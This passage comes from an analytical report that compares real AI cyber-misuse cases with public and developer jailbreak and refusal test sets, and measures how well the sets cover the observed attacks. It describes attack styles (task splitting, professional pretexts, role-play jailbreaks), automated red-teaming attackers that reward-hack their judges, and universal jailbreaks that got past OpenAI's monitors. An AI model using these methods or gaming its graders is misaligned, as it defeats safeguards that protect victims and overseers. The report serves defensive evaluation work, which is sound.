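Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun's employer also had a stake in the argument. Others took the report as a serious warning, and Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes that some respected experts urged defenders to invest immediately. Neither side's interests show whether the account is accurate.

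Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own system. She suggested that they wanted publicity. If so, GTG-1002 is a poor guide to state hackers who want to stay hidden, and many of those hackers' operations may run on models that no outside developer can monitor. But many state-linked groups have used commercial models, and they probably didn't all want attention.

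Similarly, readers of Google's reports can check the published requests from PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE, but they have to trust Google's judgement about AI's part in the zero-day exploit of May 2026.

### Correcting the counts

An analyst can start by comparing several developers' reports. Happe and colleagues read reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that hackers mostly use models to speed up existing work and rarely use them for novel attacks. A pattern that appears in all three companies' reports is less likely to come from one company's detection system. It could still come from a gap in what all three can observe, since none of them can see most use of local models.

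Overlap between sources can also give a rough idea of how much misuse the reports miss. Suppose a developer finds 40 operations, an outside firm finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The developer found 6 of the firm's 30, or 20%. If it found the same share of all operations, the total would be 40 / 0.2, or 200, of which the two lists contain only 64. Investigators share leads, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Analysts would also struggle to match cases that the sources describe under different names.

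Data from incident responders, who investigate breaches for the victims, provides another check. For example, the 832-account study found few directory and cloud attacks. Hackers may not need Claude's help with these tasks, or Anthropic may be missing the requests. Incident data can show that a technique is common enough to keep in a test set while the developer investigates, but it can't show which explanation is right.

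Because catch rates are uncertain, the analyst should publish a range for each share. In the earlier example, the record held 500 crude requests and 50 split tasks. Suppose the developer is confident that it catches half of the crude requests but knows only that it catches between 2% and 20% of the split tasks. There would then be 1,000 crude requests and between 250 and 2,500 split tasks, so split tasks would make up between 20% and 71% of the total. This range is wide, but the 9% share in the record is well below it.

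A count of zero also needs careful interpretation. If Anthropic had chosen its 832 accounts at random, an analyst could be 95% confident that a technique missing from them had a true share below about 0.36%, using the rule of thumb 3 / 832. But Anthropic didn't choose them at random. If an account using the technique were only a tenth as likely as others to enter the dataset, the limit would rise to about 3.5%.

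The case list already separates "reported absent" from "not stated". It also needs a "not observable" label for behaviour that the source could not have shown. For example, a developer's logs don't cover a model running on someone else's computer. Only "reported absent" is evidence that a behaviour didn't occur. If that label is based on a search, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the search would have caught the behaviour.

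## Describing what the synthetic attack sets contain

An analyst can describe a synthetic attack set with the same fields as a real case, although most of the fields change meaning slightly. For example, a test prompt has no hacker behind it, so the actor field records who or what wrote the prompt.

| Field for a real case | What it holds for a test set |
|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what wrote the attacks, and from what material |
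| Goal and stages | The harmful tasks and their ATT&CK tactics |
| Autonomy | The format: a single message, a conversation or an agent session |
| Attack style | How the request reaches the model, including any pretext |
| Access | Simulated accounts, keys and histories, if there are any |
| Model | The models that the writer was trying to beat |
| Outcome | How a judge decides that an attack succeeded |

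The analyst should count tasks and prompts separately. MalwareBench, a set from 2025, has 3,520 prompts but only 320 tasks, because each task, a request for malicious code, appears in 11 versions, one for each jailbreak method.

### Thirteen public sets of malicious-code prompts

Young and Moody (2026) give the fullest account of the public sets in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. They searched the literature up to May 2026 and found 13 sets that test whether models refuse to produce malicious programs. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The newest appeared in October 2025, a month before Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, so none of the designers could have learned from that case.

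The review leaves out tests of hacking knowledge and automated social engineering. Real hackers often wanted explanations or convincing emails, so other cyber tests may cover what is missing from these 13 sets of malicious code requests. The type of request also affects scores. In unpublished work, Young and Moody found that 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied more often with matching requests for code. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. An analyst should therefore record whether each prompt asks for an explanation or a working program.

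Young and Moody count seven ways of building an attack set. People wrote some of the smaller sets, and models wrote the largest. In the most common method, researchers write a few hundred requests and use templates to turn them into many more.

Only one set, MCGTest, started from real malicious code. Researchers studied 21,959 malicious repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 129 examples of malicious code that language models had written, and reduced this material to 406 prompts. Its tasks are therefore probably more realistic than those in most of the other sets, but a finished program doesn't show how its author would have asked a model for it. Young and Moody describe no set built from AI developers' records of misuse.

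Two sets are poorly suited to comparison with misuse reports. Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 ordinary programming requests that led models to write code with links to scam websites, so the model's reply puts an innocent user at risk. CIRCLE has 1,260 prompts designed to exhaust the computer on which a model runs its code, which would harm the AI provider rather than an outside victim. Scam2Prompt alone supplies roughly 1,200 of the prompts that Young and Moody count under phishing and credential theft, so including it would exaggerate how well the sets test that kind of misuse.

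### Format, style and subject

Ten of the 13 sets contain only single messages. MOCHA has conversations that split a harmful task into steps, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench have the model control an agent.

The sets also differ in attack style. In five of them, the prompts mostly ask for malicious code openly. Others use a jailbreak, such as a fictional role, or make the request look like routine programming. ASTRA, a set of 1,995 prompts from 2025, most closely matches the pretexts in the misuse reports. Its prompts present malicious requests as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Each prompt also comes with a note explaining what makes it harmful, so a coder would not have to guess the task behind the pretext. No other set in the review provides such notes.

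Young and Moody found no set that combines an explicit jailbreak with a conversation that splits the harmful task across several turns. They call this combination the natural way to attack a coding assistant that has learned to refuse. GTG-1002 used much the same approach, combining a false story with split tasks.

Their classification of styles is unclear in places. They list CySecBench among the jailbreak sets but elsewhere describe its phishing prompts as direct. Both descriptions make sense, because CySecBench pairs plain requests with a separate method for disguising them. An analyst can avoid the confusion by recording the original request and the disguise in separate fields.

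To compare subjects, Young and Moody merged the sets' own categories into 22. Six appear in at least seven sets:

- trojans and other backdoors
- information theft
- network attacks
- spyware
- ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency
- phishing and credential theft

Young and Moody suggest that these are the easiest categories to draw from public threat reports and to express in one message.

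Only two sets include supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. Attacks on firmware-like targets such as embedded devices also appear in only two sets, under a loose count. Only about 50 prompts, all from ASTRA, involve firmware itself (the software built into hardware). Five sets include ways of keeping access after a break-in, but these make up a small part of each set. The counts are approximate because several sets publish no breakdown, and the researchers assumed that the prompts in those sets were spread evenly.

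More prompts wouldn't fix every gap. Someone looking for a flaw in a router's firmware needs a copy of the firmware and tools for examining it, so a one-line request is a poor test of whether a model would help. Young and Moody distinguish this problem from gaps where a topic was merely neglected. A set can add prompts about supply-chain attacks, but firmware work may need an agent test.

### Missing evidence about the judges

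Every set needs a person or program to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal. None of the 13 sets includes figures on how often independent raters agreed on those decisions. Young and Moody looked for a measure such as Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

MalwareBench compared two model judges with human experts on 300 replies that the experts had labelled. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 67%. Because even GPT-4o disagreed with the experts on about one reply in five, a difference of a few points between two target models could easily come from the judge.

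Young and Moody didn't combine the refusal rates from different sets, because each set measures something different. Even within RMCBench, one of their older examples, the models tested in 2024 refused 40% of requests to write malicious code from a description but only 12% of requests that started from existing code. The overall refusal rate for RMCBench therefore depends heavily on how many prompts of each kind the set contains.

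### CySecBench and CyberSecEval

CySecBench, the largest of the 13 sets, shows how models can generate a test set with little human writing. Its authors used three steps:

1. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 657 terms related to ten types of attack.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo turned the terms into specific instructions.
3. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o sorted the results, removed unsuitable ones and reworded others.

This produced 12,662 prompts, or about 19 for each term. The set's variety therefore depends mostly on the original 657 terms. A model asked for hacking terms will probably favour those common in public writing about hacking, and none of the three steps checks whether hackers ask models about these terms.

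The disguising method succeeded against ChatGPT 65.4% of the time, Gemini 88.4% and Claude 17.4%. These rates come from a sample of the prompts, tested on models that are now old. They also combine the effects of the disguise and the requests, so they don't show how the models would have responded to the plain prompts.

CyberSecEval, a series of tests from Meta, is based on ATT&CK. Its first release, in December 2023, has 100 requests for help in each of ten categories: reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Later releases added other tests, including one in which a model runs a simulated ransomware attack.

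Four of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK version 18 have no category of their own: resource development, initial access, credential access and impact. Some of the 1,000 requests may still involve these tactics. For example, a request filed under collection could also ask for passwords. Meta chose equal group sizes for the test. They let a tester compare categories with the same precision, but they aren't estimates of how often hackers use each tactic.

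*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) explains that each CyberSecEval request comes with an attack goal, and a judge decides whether the reply would help achieve it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model from Meta, gave useful help with 98.1% of the 1,000 requests, but refused 98.4% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a general set of harmful requests. Many CyberSecEval requests may look like ordinary technical work, or the judge may be too quick to count a reply as help. Either way, a model's refusal rate on one set can be a very poor guide to its rate on the other.

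### How automated red teaming produces attacks

Another weakness of public sets is that developers can train on them. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that fixed tests may therefore give a false sense of security. Automated red teaming is one way to address this, because it keeps producing new attacks.

Researchers developed several families of attack before 2025, and newer systems still draw on them. Besides optimised suffixes, these attacks include iterative rewriting, in which an attacker model rewords a request after each failure, and role play, in which the attacker asks the target model to act as a character with no rules.

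Padmakumar and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a more general attacker that accepts a goal in ordinary language. Their process works like this:

1. A person describes the goal, such as getting a model to write malware.
2. A large model suggests specific examples and ways to disguise them. It also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for deciding whether a reply achieves the goal.
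3. The attacker model receives one example and one disguise, and writes an attack.
4. The target model replies.
5. A judge model applies the rubric to the reply.
6. The attacker earns a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or loses 0.2 if its output contains no usable attack. Training then makes the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely.

Some systems improve their attacks through search, without training the attacker model. In the one that Halloran used, a scoring model grades each reply, and the attacker tries again until the grade passes a threshold, up to a limit of 20 attempts.

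Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on 15 goals, most of which involved insults, profanity or sexual content. They tested it on six others, including malware and code for breaking into web applications. Training raised the average success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the new ones, although an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%. For some of the new goals, success peaked early and then fell as training continued, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised in the first 15.

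An attacker trained mostly on offensive language gained some ability to obtain malicious code. Because this improvement was smaller, a developer can't assume that an attacker with a high overall success rate is good at finding cyber weaknesses.

### Why the attacks drift towards the judge

The attacker model earns no reward for resembling a real hacker. Suppose it tries three styles of attack 100 times each. Role-play succeeds 30 times, a claim to be a security consultant 10 times and an undisguised technical question twice. If the tester keeps only the successful attacks, role-play makes up 71% of the set, the consultant claim 24% and the undisguised question 5%. Training would increase the imbalance, because the attacker would use role-play more often in the next round.

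The resulting shares describe the target's weaknesses as scored by the judge. They can help someone repair the target, but they don't show which styles hackers prefer, and many of the real actors never needed to disguise their requests.

The attacker can also exploit mistakes in the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Padmakumar and colleagues first tried training an attacker on one goal at a time, with a simple detector supplying the reward. This produced less complex attacks and more reward hacking. When the goal was malware, the detector checked for patterns that indicate code. One attack that the researchers list as successful was a request that a network administrator might also make, for a simple script to monitor network traffic. The target supplied the script, along with a warning about getting permission.

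Hackers also ask for ordinary-looking scripts, so the attack may be realistic. But the detector couldn't determine whether the script would help anyone do harm, and a set full of such successes would mostly measure how readily the target writes code.

The full process, which used varied examples and a separate rubric for each goal, produced few signs of reward hacking. But the success rate was zero for some of the new goals, because the large model had changed the goal while elaborating it and the detector was no longer checking for what the attacker was pursuing.

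Training didn't make the attacks more varied either. On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained ones. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes helped, but it made training less stable, and some attackers performed very poorly. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had worked on the same trade-off earlier in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They note that previous methods usually achieved either diversity or success, so they generated a varied list of goals first and then trained the attacker.

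A model still selects the goals. Software that measures diversity can rate two attacks as very different even when both are requests for the same malware, so an analyst should check the variety of tasks separately from the variety of styles.

### Tests that OpenAI builds from its own traffic

Developers can build tests from their users' conversations, which outside researchers rarely see. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks this way, and they cover several kinds of harm. It introduced them because recent models were scoring too well on its earlier tests. The benchmarks concentrate on conversations that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

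Choosing conversations for their difficulty, like choosing attacks for their success, may remove common requests that models already refuse reliably and keep unusual ones that confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released in February, adds that these chat tests don't reflect the real risks of such a model.

OpenAI built separate cyber tests for GPT-5.3-Codex. The tests combine production data, which shows how people really write, with synthetic data for situations that are rare in production. They include chats and agent sessions, some with several turns. The scenarios draw on ATT&CK and cover attack and defence, with both legitimate and harmful requests. None of the examples overlap with the training data.

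This design is broader than that of any public set in the review, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of examples or the proportions. Outsiders can't tell whether production data makes up 10% or 90% of the set, how many examples are agent sessions, or which ATT&CK tactics appear most often.

The production examples aren't a random sample either. OpenAI chose some because a classifier had flagged them, which favours misuse that the classifier can already recognise. It chose others by clustering, in which software groups similar prompts so that testers can draw from many groups. This brings in unusual requests but hides how common each kind is. If one group holds 10,000 prompts and another holds 10, taking five from each makes them look equally frequent.

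OpenAI's threat model concentrates on large, sustained campaigns, which the company distinguishes from what it calls conventional abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. A synthetic set that followed this threat model closely could include less of the everyday crime described in many misuse reports, although OpenAI's category of harmful actions still includes malware and credential theft.

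### Tests of OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI tested the two monitors around GPT-5.3-Codex on different data. The first monitor checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it on examples that represent production traffic and were labeled by a model.

The second monitor judges how dangerous the content is. For it, OpenAI collected jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example and compared their standards, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they agreed. On users' prompts, the monitor flagged 77.8% of the content it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. Both figures come from deliberately hard examples, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic.

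People also attacked the second monitor directly. In one exercise, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them six requests and asked for a method that worked on all of them. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 that worked on at least four of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed its own universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It used a single message and succeeded on 77.8% of the requests in a set that OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 attempts at each.

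In a second exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for any harmful content that the monitor failed to block. They submitted 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132 misses. OpenAI kept these examples for later tests. This exercise can reveal tasks that the designers hadn't considered, whereas the first gives many ways of presenting the same six tasks.

### Automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

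By July 2026 OpenAI was relying much more on automation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a chip used to run AI models. That is a serious effort, but the figure doesn't show which hacking tasks the attackers pursued or how varied their methods were.

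OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a single method that works every time is much more valuable to an attacker. Serious help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of turns. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the work takes more time and resources, and the model performs worse.

The argument is convincing for requests the model would refuse. It is weaker when an attacker splits the work into requests the model accepts, as GTG-1002 did, because most of the turns need no jailbreak. OpenAI listed such task splitting as an "under-studied" risk in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Even a thorough search for universal jailbreaks would leave much of that risk untested.

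OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 in conversations where attackers probed the model and changed their approach over several turns. The attackers' strategies were based on OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises. As in the later tests of Astra, one harmful reply is enough to fail the model, so one grading error can change the result. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model would have about a 63% chance of failing over 100 attempts. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 results as directional because it was still improving the test.

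GPT-Red, the best-known of OpenAI's automated attackers, is an agent trained to discover prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trains it together with several defender models, and rewards GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting.

OpenAI later used attackers including GPT-Red to write the fixed list of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, which covers violence and biological risks as well as cybersecurity. Prompt injection, which hijacks a model that is working for someone else, is a different problem from cyber misuse, in which someone persuades a model to help with a crime. Some of the same tricks may work for both, but success at one doesn't show that an attacker writes realistic requests for the other.

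Such a list can also bias comparisons between models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a random 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, that model will refuse none of them, while the second will refuse about 90%. OpenAI told its attackers to beat earlier GPT models, so part of Astra's advantage over those models could come from this selection.

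OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers that it describes as quite different from those used in training, but it doesn't explain how they differed. OpenAI doesn't describe the cyber jailbreak tests behind its 91.5% refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell which tasks or styles account for the other 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions new rounds of automated red teaming before Astra's release but doesn't describe the attacks.

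### A sample of ordinary conversations

OpenAI does use one method to estimate how often a model will break the company's rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke the rules. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would count as harassment.

This avoids the bias towards difficult conversations, but it suits common problems better than hacking. The sample leaves out ChatGPT users who opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all work done through other products. Replacing only the last reply can't show how a hacker would have responded to a refusal. If one conversation in 100,000 involved serious cyber misuse, a sample of a million would contain only about ten examples.

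### The same fields for each set

The table gives the main fields for sets with enough published detail. "Mixed" means the set includes more than one kind, in proportions OpenAI doesn't publish.

| Set | Written by | Tasks | Format | Attack style | Main details not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CySecBench | Models | Ten attack types | Single message | Direct, with a separate disguise | Agreement between raters |
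| CyberSecEval, first release | Templates and models | Ten ATT&CK categories, 100 requests each | Single message | Direct | Agreement between raters |
| ASTRA | Models, guided by a map of security concepts | 41 groups of techniques | Single message | Professional pretexts | Agreement between raters |
| NVIDIA's attacker | Trained attacker model | 21 goals, few about hacking | Single message | Disguises suggested by a model | Share of each disguise among the successes |
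| GPT-5.3-Codex cyber tests | Users and synthetic sources | Harmful, dual-use and legitimate work | Mixed | Mixed | Size and all proportions |
| GPT-5.6 adaptive jailbreak test | Attackers based on internal red teaming | Harmful requests | Conversation | Changes after each reply | Share of each task and style |
| GPT-6 Astra fixed jailbreak list | Attacker models, half the prompts from one kept out of training | Cyber, biological and violent harm | Fixed prompts | Jailbreaks aimed at earlier models | Hacking tasks and share of each style |

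An outside analyst can download most of the public sets and calculate the proportions that were not reported. For OpenAI's sets, the analyst can record only that a format or kind of request is present, not what share of the set it makes up.

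## Measuring coverage and overweighting

Once real cases and test prompts carry the same labels, an analyst can compare their proportions. For each category, call its share of observed misuse p and its share of the test set q. Three measures describe how well the two match:

- Coverage is the sum of p over every category where q is above zero. It gives the share of observed misuse that falls in categories the test set contains.
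- The overweight ratio is q divided by p. At a ratio of 5, a category takes up five times as much of the test set as of the observed misuse. Below 1, the set underweights it.
- Total variation distance is half the sum of |p − q| over all categories. It runs from 0% for identical proportions to 100% for no overlap, and it equals the share of the test set that someone would have to replace to match the observed misuse.

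Here is an invented example:

| Category | Observed misuse (p) | Test set (q) | Overweight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Malware | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| Lateral movement | 10% | 80% | 8 |

Coverage is 60% because the set has no malware prompts. The differences are 30, 40 and 70 points, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 70%. Adding a single malware prompt would raise coverage to 100% but barely change the distance, which is a good reason to publish both. The ratio is undefined when p is zero, so those categories need a separate list.

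Shares of observed misuse must be calculated from observations rather than accounts, because one account can count in several categories, so shares of accounts add up to more than 100%. For example, lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of the accounts that Anthropic studied. Dividing a 10% share of test prompts by that figure gives a ratio of only 1.5, but it compares a share of prompts with a share of accounts.

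Observation shares have their own bias because they give more weight to accounts that use more techniques. According to TechTarget, some actors in Verizon's version of the Anthropic data used as many as 40 or 50 techniques. Each of them counts about three times as much as a typical account with 16. Anyone with the full list of techniques for each account can correct this by giving every account a total weight of one, divided among its techniques.

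### CyberSecEval and Anthropic's banned accounts

Meta's CyberSecEval suits this comparison because its categories follow ATT&CK. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, wrote 100 requests for each of ten categories, so each category's share of the set, q, is 10%. The set is still in use, and in 2026 Halloran ran its 1,000 requests on six models and their altered versions.

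For the real shares, Guru and colleagues state exact figures for four tactics in the text of their 832-account study, and they give enough detail to set limits on two more:

| Tactic | Test set (q) | Anthropic's observations (p) | Overweight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 10% | 0.7% | 14 |
| Privilege escalation | 10% | 2.4% | 4.2 |
| Exfiltration | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| Defence evasion | 10% | Over 8.7% | Under 1.2 |
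| Impact | No category | 2.8% | 0 |
| Resource development | No category | At least 4.1% | 0 |

Resource development is the most surprising gap, because it contains the most common technique in the study. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop capabilities such as malware. Each contributed at least one observation, so the tactic makes up at least 574 / 13,873, or 4.1%. The true figure is probably higher, since the tactic includes other techniques. For defence evasion, the lower limit is the combined share of lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact, because Guru and colleagues remark that it makes up a larger share than those four together.

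These figures also put bounds on the two overall measures. Coverage can't exceed 93.1%, which is what remains after subtracting impact and the minimum for resource development, and it must be lower still because initial access and credential access have no category either. Both columns of shares add up to 100%, so the total excess in some categories equals the total shortfall in others, and the total variation distance equals either one. The first three rows have a combined excess of 24.1 points, so the distance is at least that large, and matching Anthropic's observations would require replacing at least 24% of the prompts.

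The mix of tactics in an attack set affects a model's score because models refuse some more often than others. The models that Bhatt and colleagues tested in 2023 refused requests about evasion and execution most often, and helped more readily with discovery and reconnaissance. The Llama 3 models in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) refused privilege escalation more often than reconnaissance.

Suppose a newer model refuses 90% of requests for lateral movement, privilege escalation and exfiltration, and 50% of all other requests. Those three tactics make up 30% of CyberSecEval's mix, so the model would refuse 62% of requests there (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50). They make up only 5.9% of Anthropic's observations, and the same model would refuse about 52% of requests with that mix.

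A mismatched mix can move the score by at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates. In this example, the limit is 24.1% of 40 points, or about 9.6 points. This limit assumes that the model refuses test prompts and real requests in the same category at the same rate. If real requests are written in a different style, the error can be much larger.

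These results cover only one test set and one developer's banned accounts, and Anthropic's figures depend on what it detected. If a request for lateral movement were only a fifth as likely as other requests to enter the record, the tactic's true share would be about 3.4% and the ratio would fall from 14 to about 3. The overweighting would disappear only if such a request were about a sixteenth as likely as others to enter the record.

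The real shares may also have changed since March 2026, when the study's data ends. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes several operations in which Claude worked inside victims' networks. Those cases were hand-picked, so we can't calculate new shares from them, but they are a reason to repeat the calculation when newer counts appear.

### Whether later CyberSecEval tests fill the gaps

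Meta added tests to CyberSecEval in 2024, some of which involve the missing tactics. According to Young and Moody, the second release includes exercises in exploiting software flaws, and the third includes automated spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) and a simulated ransomware attack run by an agent. Phishing is a common way to gain initial access, and ransomware falls under the impact tactic.

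But the phishing and ransomware tests mainly measure how well a model performs, while the 1,000 requests measure whether it will help at all. A simulation of how competently an agent spreads ransomware doesn't measure how often a developer's model refuses to write it.

Pooling the parts into one set of proportions would cause other problems. The ransomware simulation is a single scenario with many steps, so counting it as one prompt out of a thousand makes no sense. The second release also has 500 prompts about abusing a code interpreter, the tool in which a model runs its own code, and 100 of them involve privilege escalation. Adding these 500 to the original 1,000 would raise privilege escalation's share from 10% to 13.3% and its overweight ratio from 4.2 to 5.6. But those prompts mostly involve attacks on the system that hosts the model, whereas Anthropic's accounts were attacking other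 people.

The later tests therefore narrow the gap for initial access and impact, but they don't give a share for either that can be compared with p. None of them is dedicated to credential access.

### Errors from mismatched labels

Resource development may be less neglected than the table suggests. Many of the 1,000 requests are for code. Meta classified these by purpose, so a request for a program that copies data out of a network went under exfiltration. Anthropic would probably have labeled the same request as both exfiltration and malware development.

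Suppose 600 of the requests ask for malicious code and an analyst adds the second label to each. The set would then have 1,600 labels, 37.5% of them for resource development. Every other category would fall from 10% to 6.25%, and lateral movement's ratio would drop from 14 to about 9, even though the prompts were the same. The safest approach is to relabel the test prompts, or at least a random sample of them, with the rules that produced the real counts.

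A tactic's share also depends on how techniques that ATT&CK lists under more than one tactic are counted. Version 18 lists process injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate program, under both defence evasion and privilege escalation. Guru and colleagues seem to have counted it only as defence evasion, since 30.3% of accounts used it but only 22.5% used Claude for privilege escalation and impact. Moving those accounts' process injection to privilege escalation would raise that tactic's share to at least 4.2% and lower its overweight ratio to at most 2.4, little more than half the figure in the table.

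*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) provides a second test set, with 100 prompts that ask for everyday technical help with an attack. A prompt can have several labels, and the paper's table of 12 tactics contains 126 labels in total. Privilege escalation has 16 of them, which is 16% of the prompts but 12.7% of the labels. Its overweight ratio is therefore 6.7 when calculated from prompts and 5.3 when calculated from labels. Using labels is better here because Anthropic's accounts could also receive many labels each.

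The same table also reports a different kind of coverage from the one defined above. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divided the number of prompts for each tactic by the number of techniques they counted for it in ATT&CK. Collection has 17 prompts and 109 techniques, so its figure is 15.6%. Hackers may never ask a model about most of the techniques in ATT&CK, so a set could score badly on this measure and still cover nearly all observed misuse.

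The paper's table also has no rows for exfiltration or impact, although the paper gives securely wiping a disk as an example of its dual-use requests and calls this a common impact technique. The set may therefore cover impact even though the table doesn't list it, so an analyst using only the table would enter a zero for impact that might be wrong.

### Errors from coarse categories

Broad categories can hide large mismatches. MITRE defines 64 techniques for defence evasion across its catalogues for business networks and mobile devices, and Anthropic observed 32 of them. A test set could fill that category with the other 32 and still count as covering defence evasion.

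In a less extreme case, suppose evasion makes up 20% of both the observed misuse and the test set. Real actors divide their evasion requests equally between disguising code and disabling security tools, but every evasion prompt in the test set is about disguising code. The evasion shares match exactly when requests are grouped by tactic. When they are grouped by technique, however, the set covers only half of the real evasion requests, the ratio for disguising code is 2, and the total variation distance rises by 10 points. Merging categories never raises this distance and can lower it, so a developer could make a poor set look better by reporting broader categories.

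Very fine categories may contain too few examples to give reliable measures. Anthropic's observations fall under 482 entries, so a set of 1,000 prompts would average about two per entry. Many entries' shares of real misuse would be based on only one or two accounts, making their ratios unstable. An analyst can report the measures for tactics and also for the most common techniques, where the counts are large enough to trust.

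Sometimes even the test set's share is a guess. For example, an overweight ratio calculated from Young and Moody's coverage map would depend partly on their assumption that some sets spread their prompts evenly.

### Why frequency is not enough

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's set has no prompts for lateral movement. Under the formula, this omission lowers its coverage by only 0.7 percentage points, even though lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor in Anthropic's study. An intruder who can't move beyond one employee's laptop usually has much less to steal or destroy.

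Weighting each category by its mean risk score, which was 56.4 for lateral movement and 46.8 for all accounts, raises lateral movement's share from 0.7% to about 0.84% (0.7% × 56.4 / 46.8). The overweight ratio falls only from 14 to 12. Even if every lateral movement account had scored the maximum of 100, the weighted share would be about 1.5%.

The correction is so weak partly because each account gets only one score. If an actor used Claude to disguise a file and then to move through a hospital's network, the same score counts equally towards both techniques. The score also adds up intent, skill, the choice of interface and other factors that are poor indicators of how much damage a particular request could do.

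An overweight ratio can also be read as an unstated judgement about severity. On Anthropic's figures, giving lateral movement a tenth of the test set makes sense if one such request matters about 16 times as much as the average request of another kind. A security expert might well defend that number, but would need an argument that the risk scores don't provide.

Another option is to calculate the shares for high-risk actors alone. Guru and colleagues report that several techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group. These include extracting stored passwords and using remote services for lateral movement (moving between machines). If lateral movement as a whole followed the same pattern, its share among those actors would be between 2.1% and 3.5%, and the overweight ratio would be between about 3 and 5. The evidence is limited, though, because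 fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote services.

Frequency can also greatly understate the importance of a single operation. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score, but its 30 techniques, each counted once, would make up only about 0.2% of the observations. An analyst should therefore rate severity, meaning the damage that a successful request could enable, in a separate column from p. Readers can then see which parts of a test set are based on observed frequency and which on a judgement about harm.

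### Comparing attack styles

An analyst can't do the same calculation for attack style, because most misuse reports omit how the actor presented the request. Without a reliable p, the analyst can only record which styles appear. The table compares the real cases with five public sets. The last column covers the everyday technical requests that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote.

| Attack style | Real cases | CyberSecEval, first release | ASTRA | MOCHA | MalwareBench | Lukošiūtė and Swanda |
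|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral technical request | Yes | Some | No | As part of a split task | No | Yes |
| Professional pretext | Yes | Some | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Some |
| Explicit jailbreak template | Simple roles only | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Task split across messages | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Saved instructions or notes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
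| New wording after a refusal | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The entry for pretexts in CyberSecEval needs explaining because Young and Moody class the set as direct. Bhatt and colleagues built each request from an opening, a context and an attack technique, and their sample openings introduce the user as a researcher, security analyst or security tester. These are pretexts, though much less detailed than ASTRA's stories about audits and penetration tests. A Llama model then rewrote the requests to add variety, and an analyst would have to read the final 1,000 to find out how many kept the pretext.

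The bottom two rows are empty for every set. Adding more fixed prompts won't fill the row for responses to refusals, because a fixed prompt can't change after the model refuses. Saved instructions are easier to add, since a tester can put a file of notes before the request.

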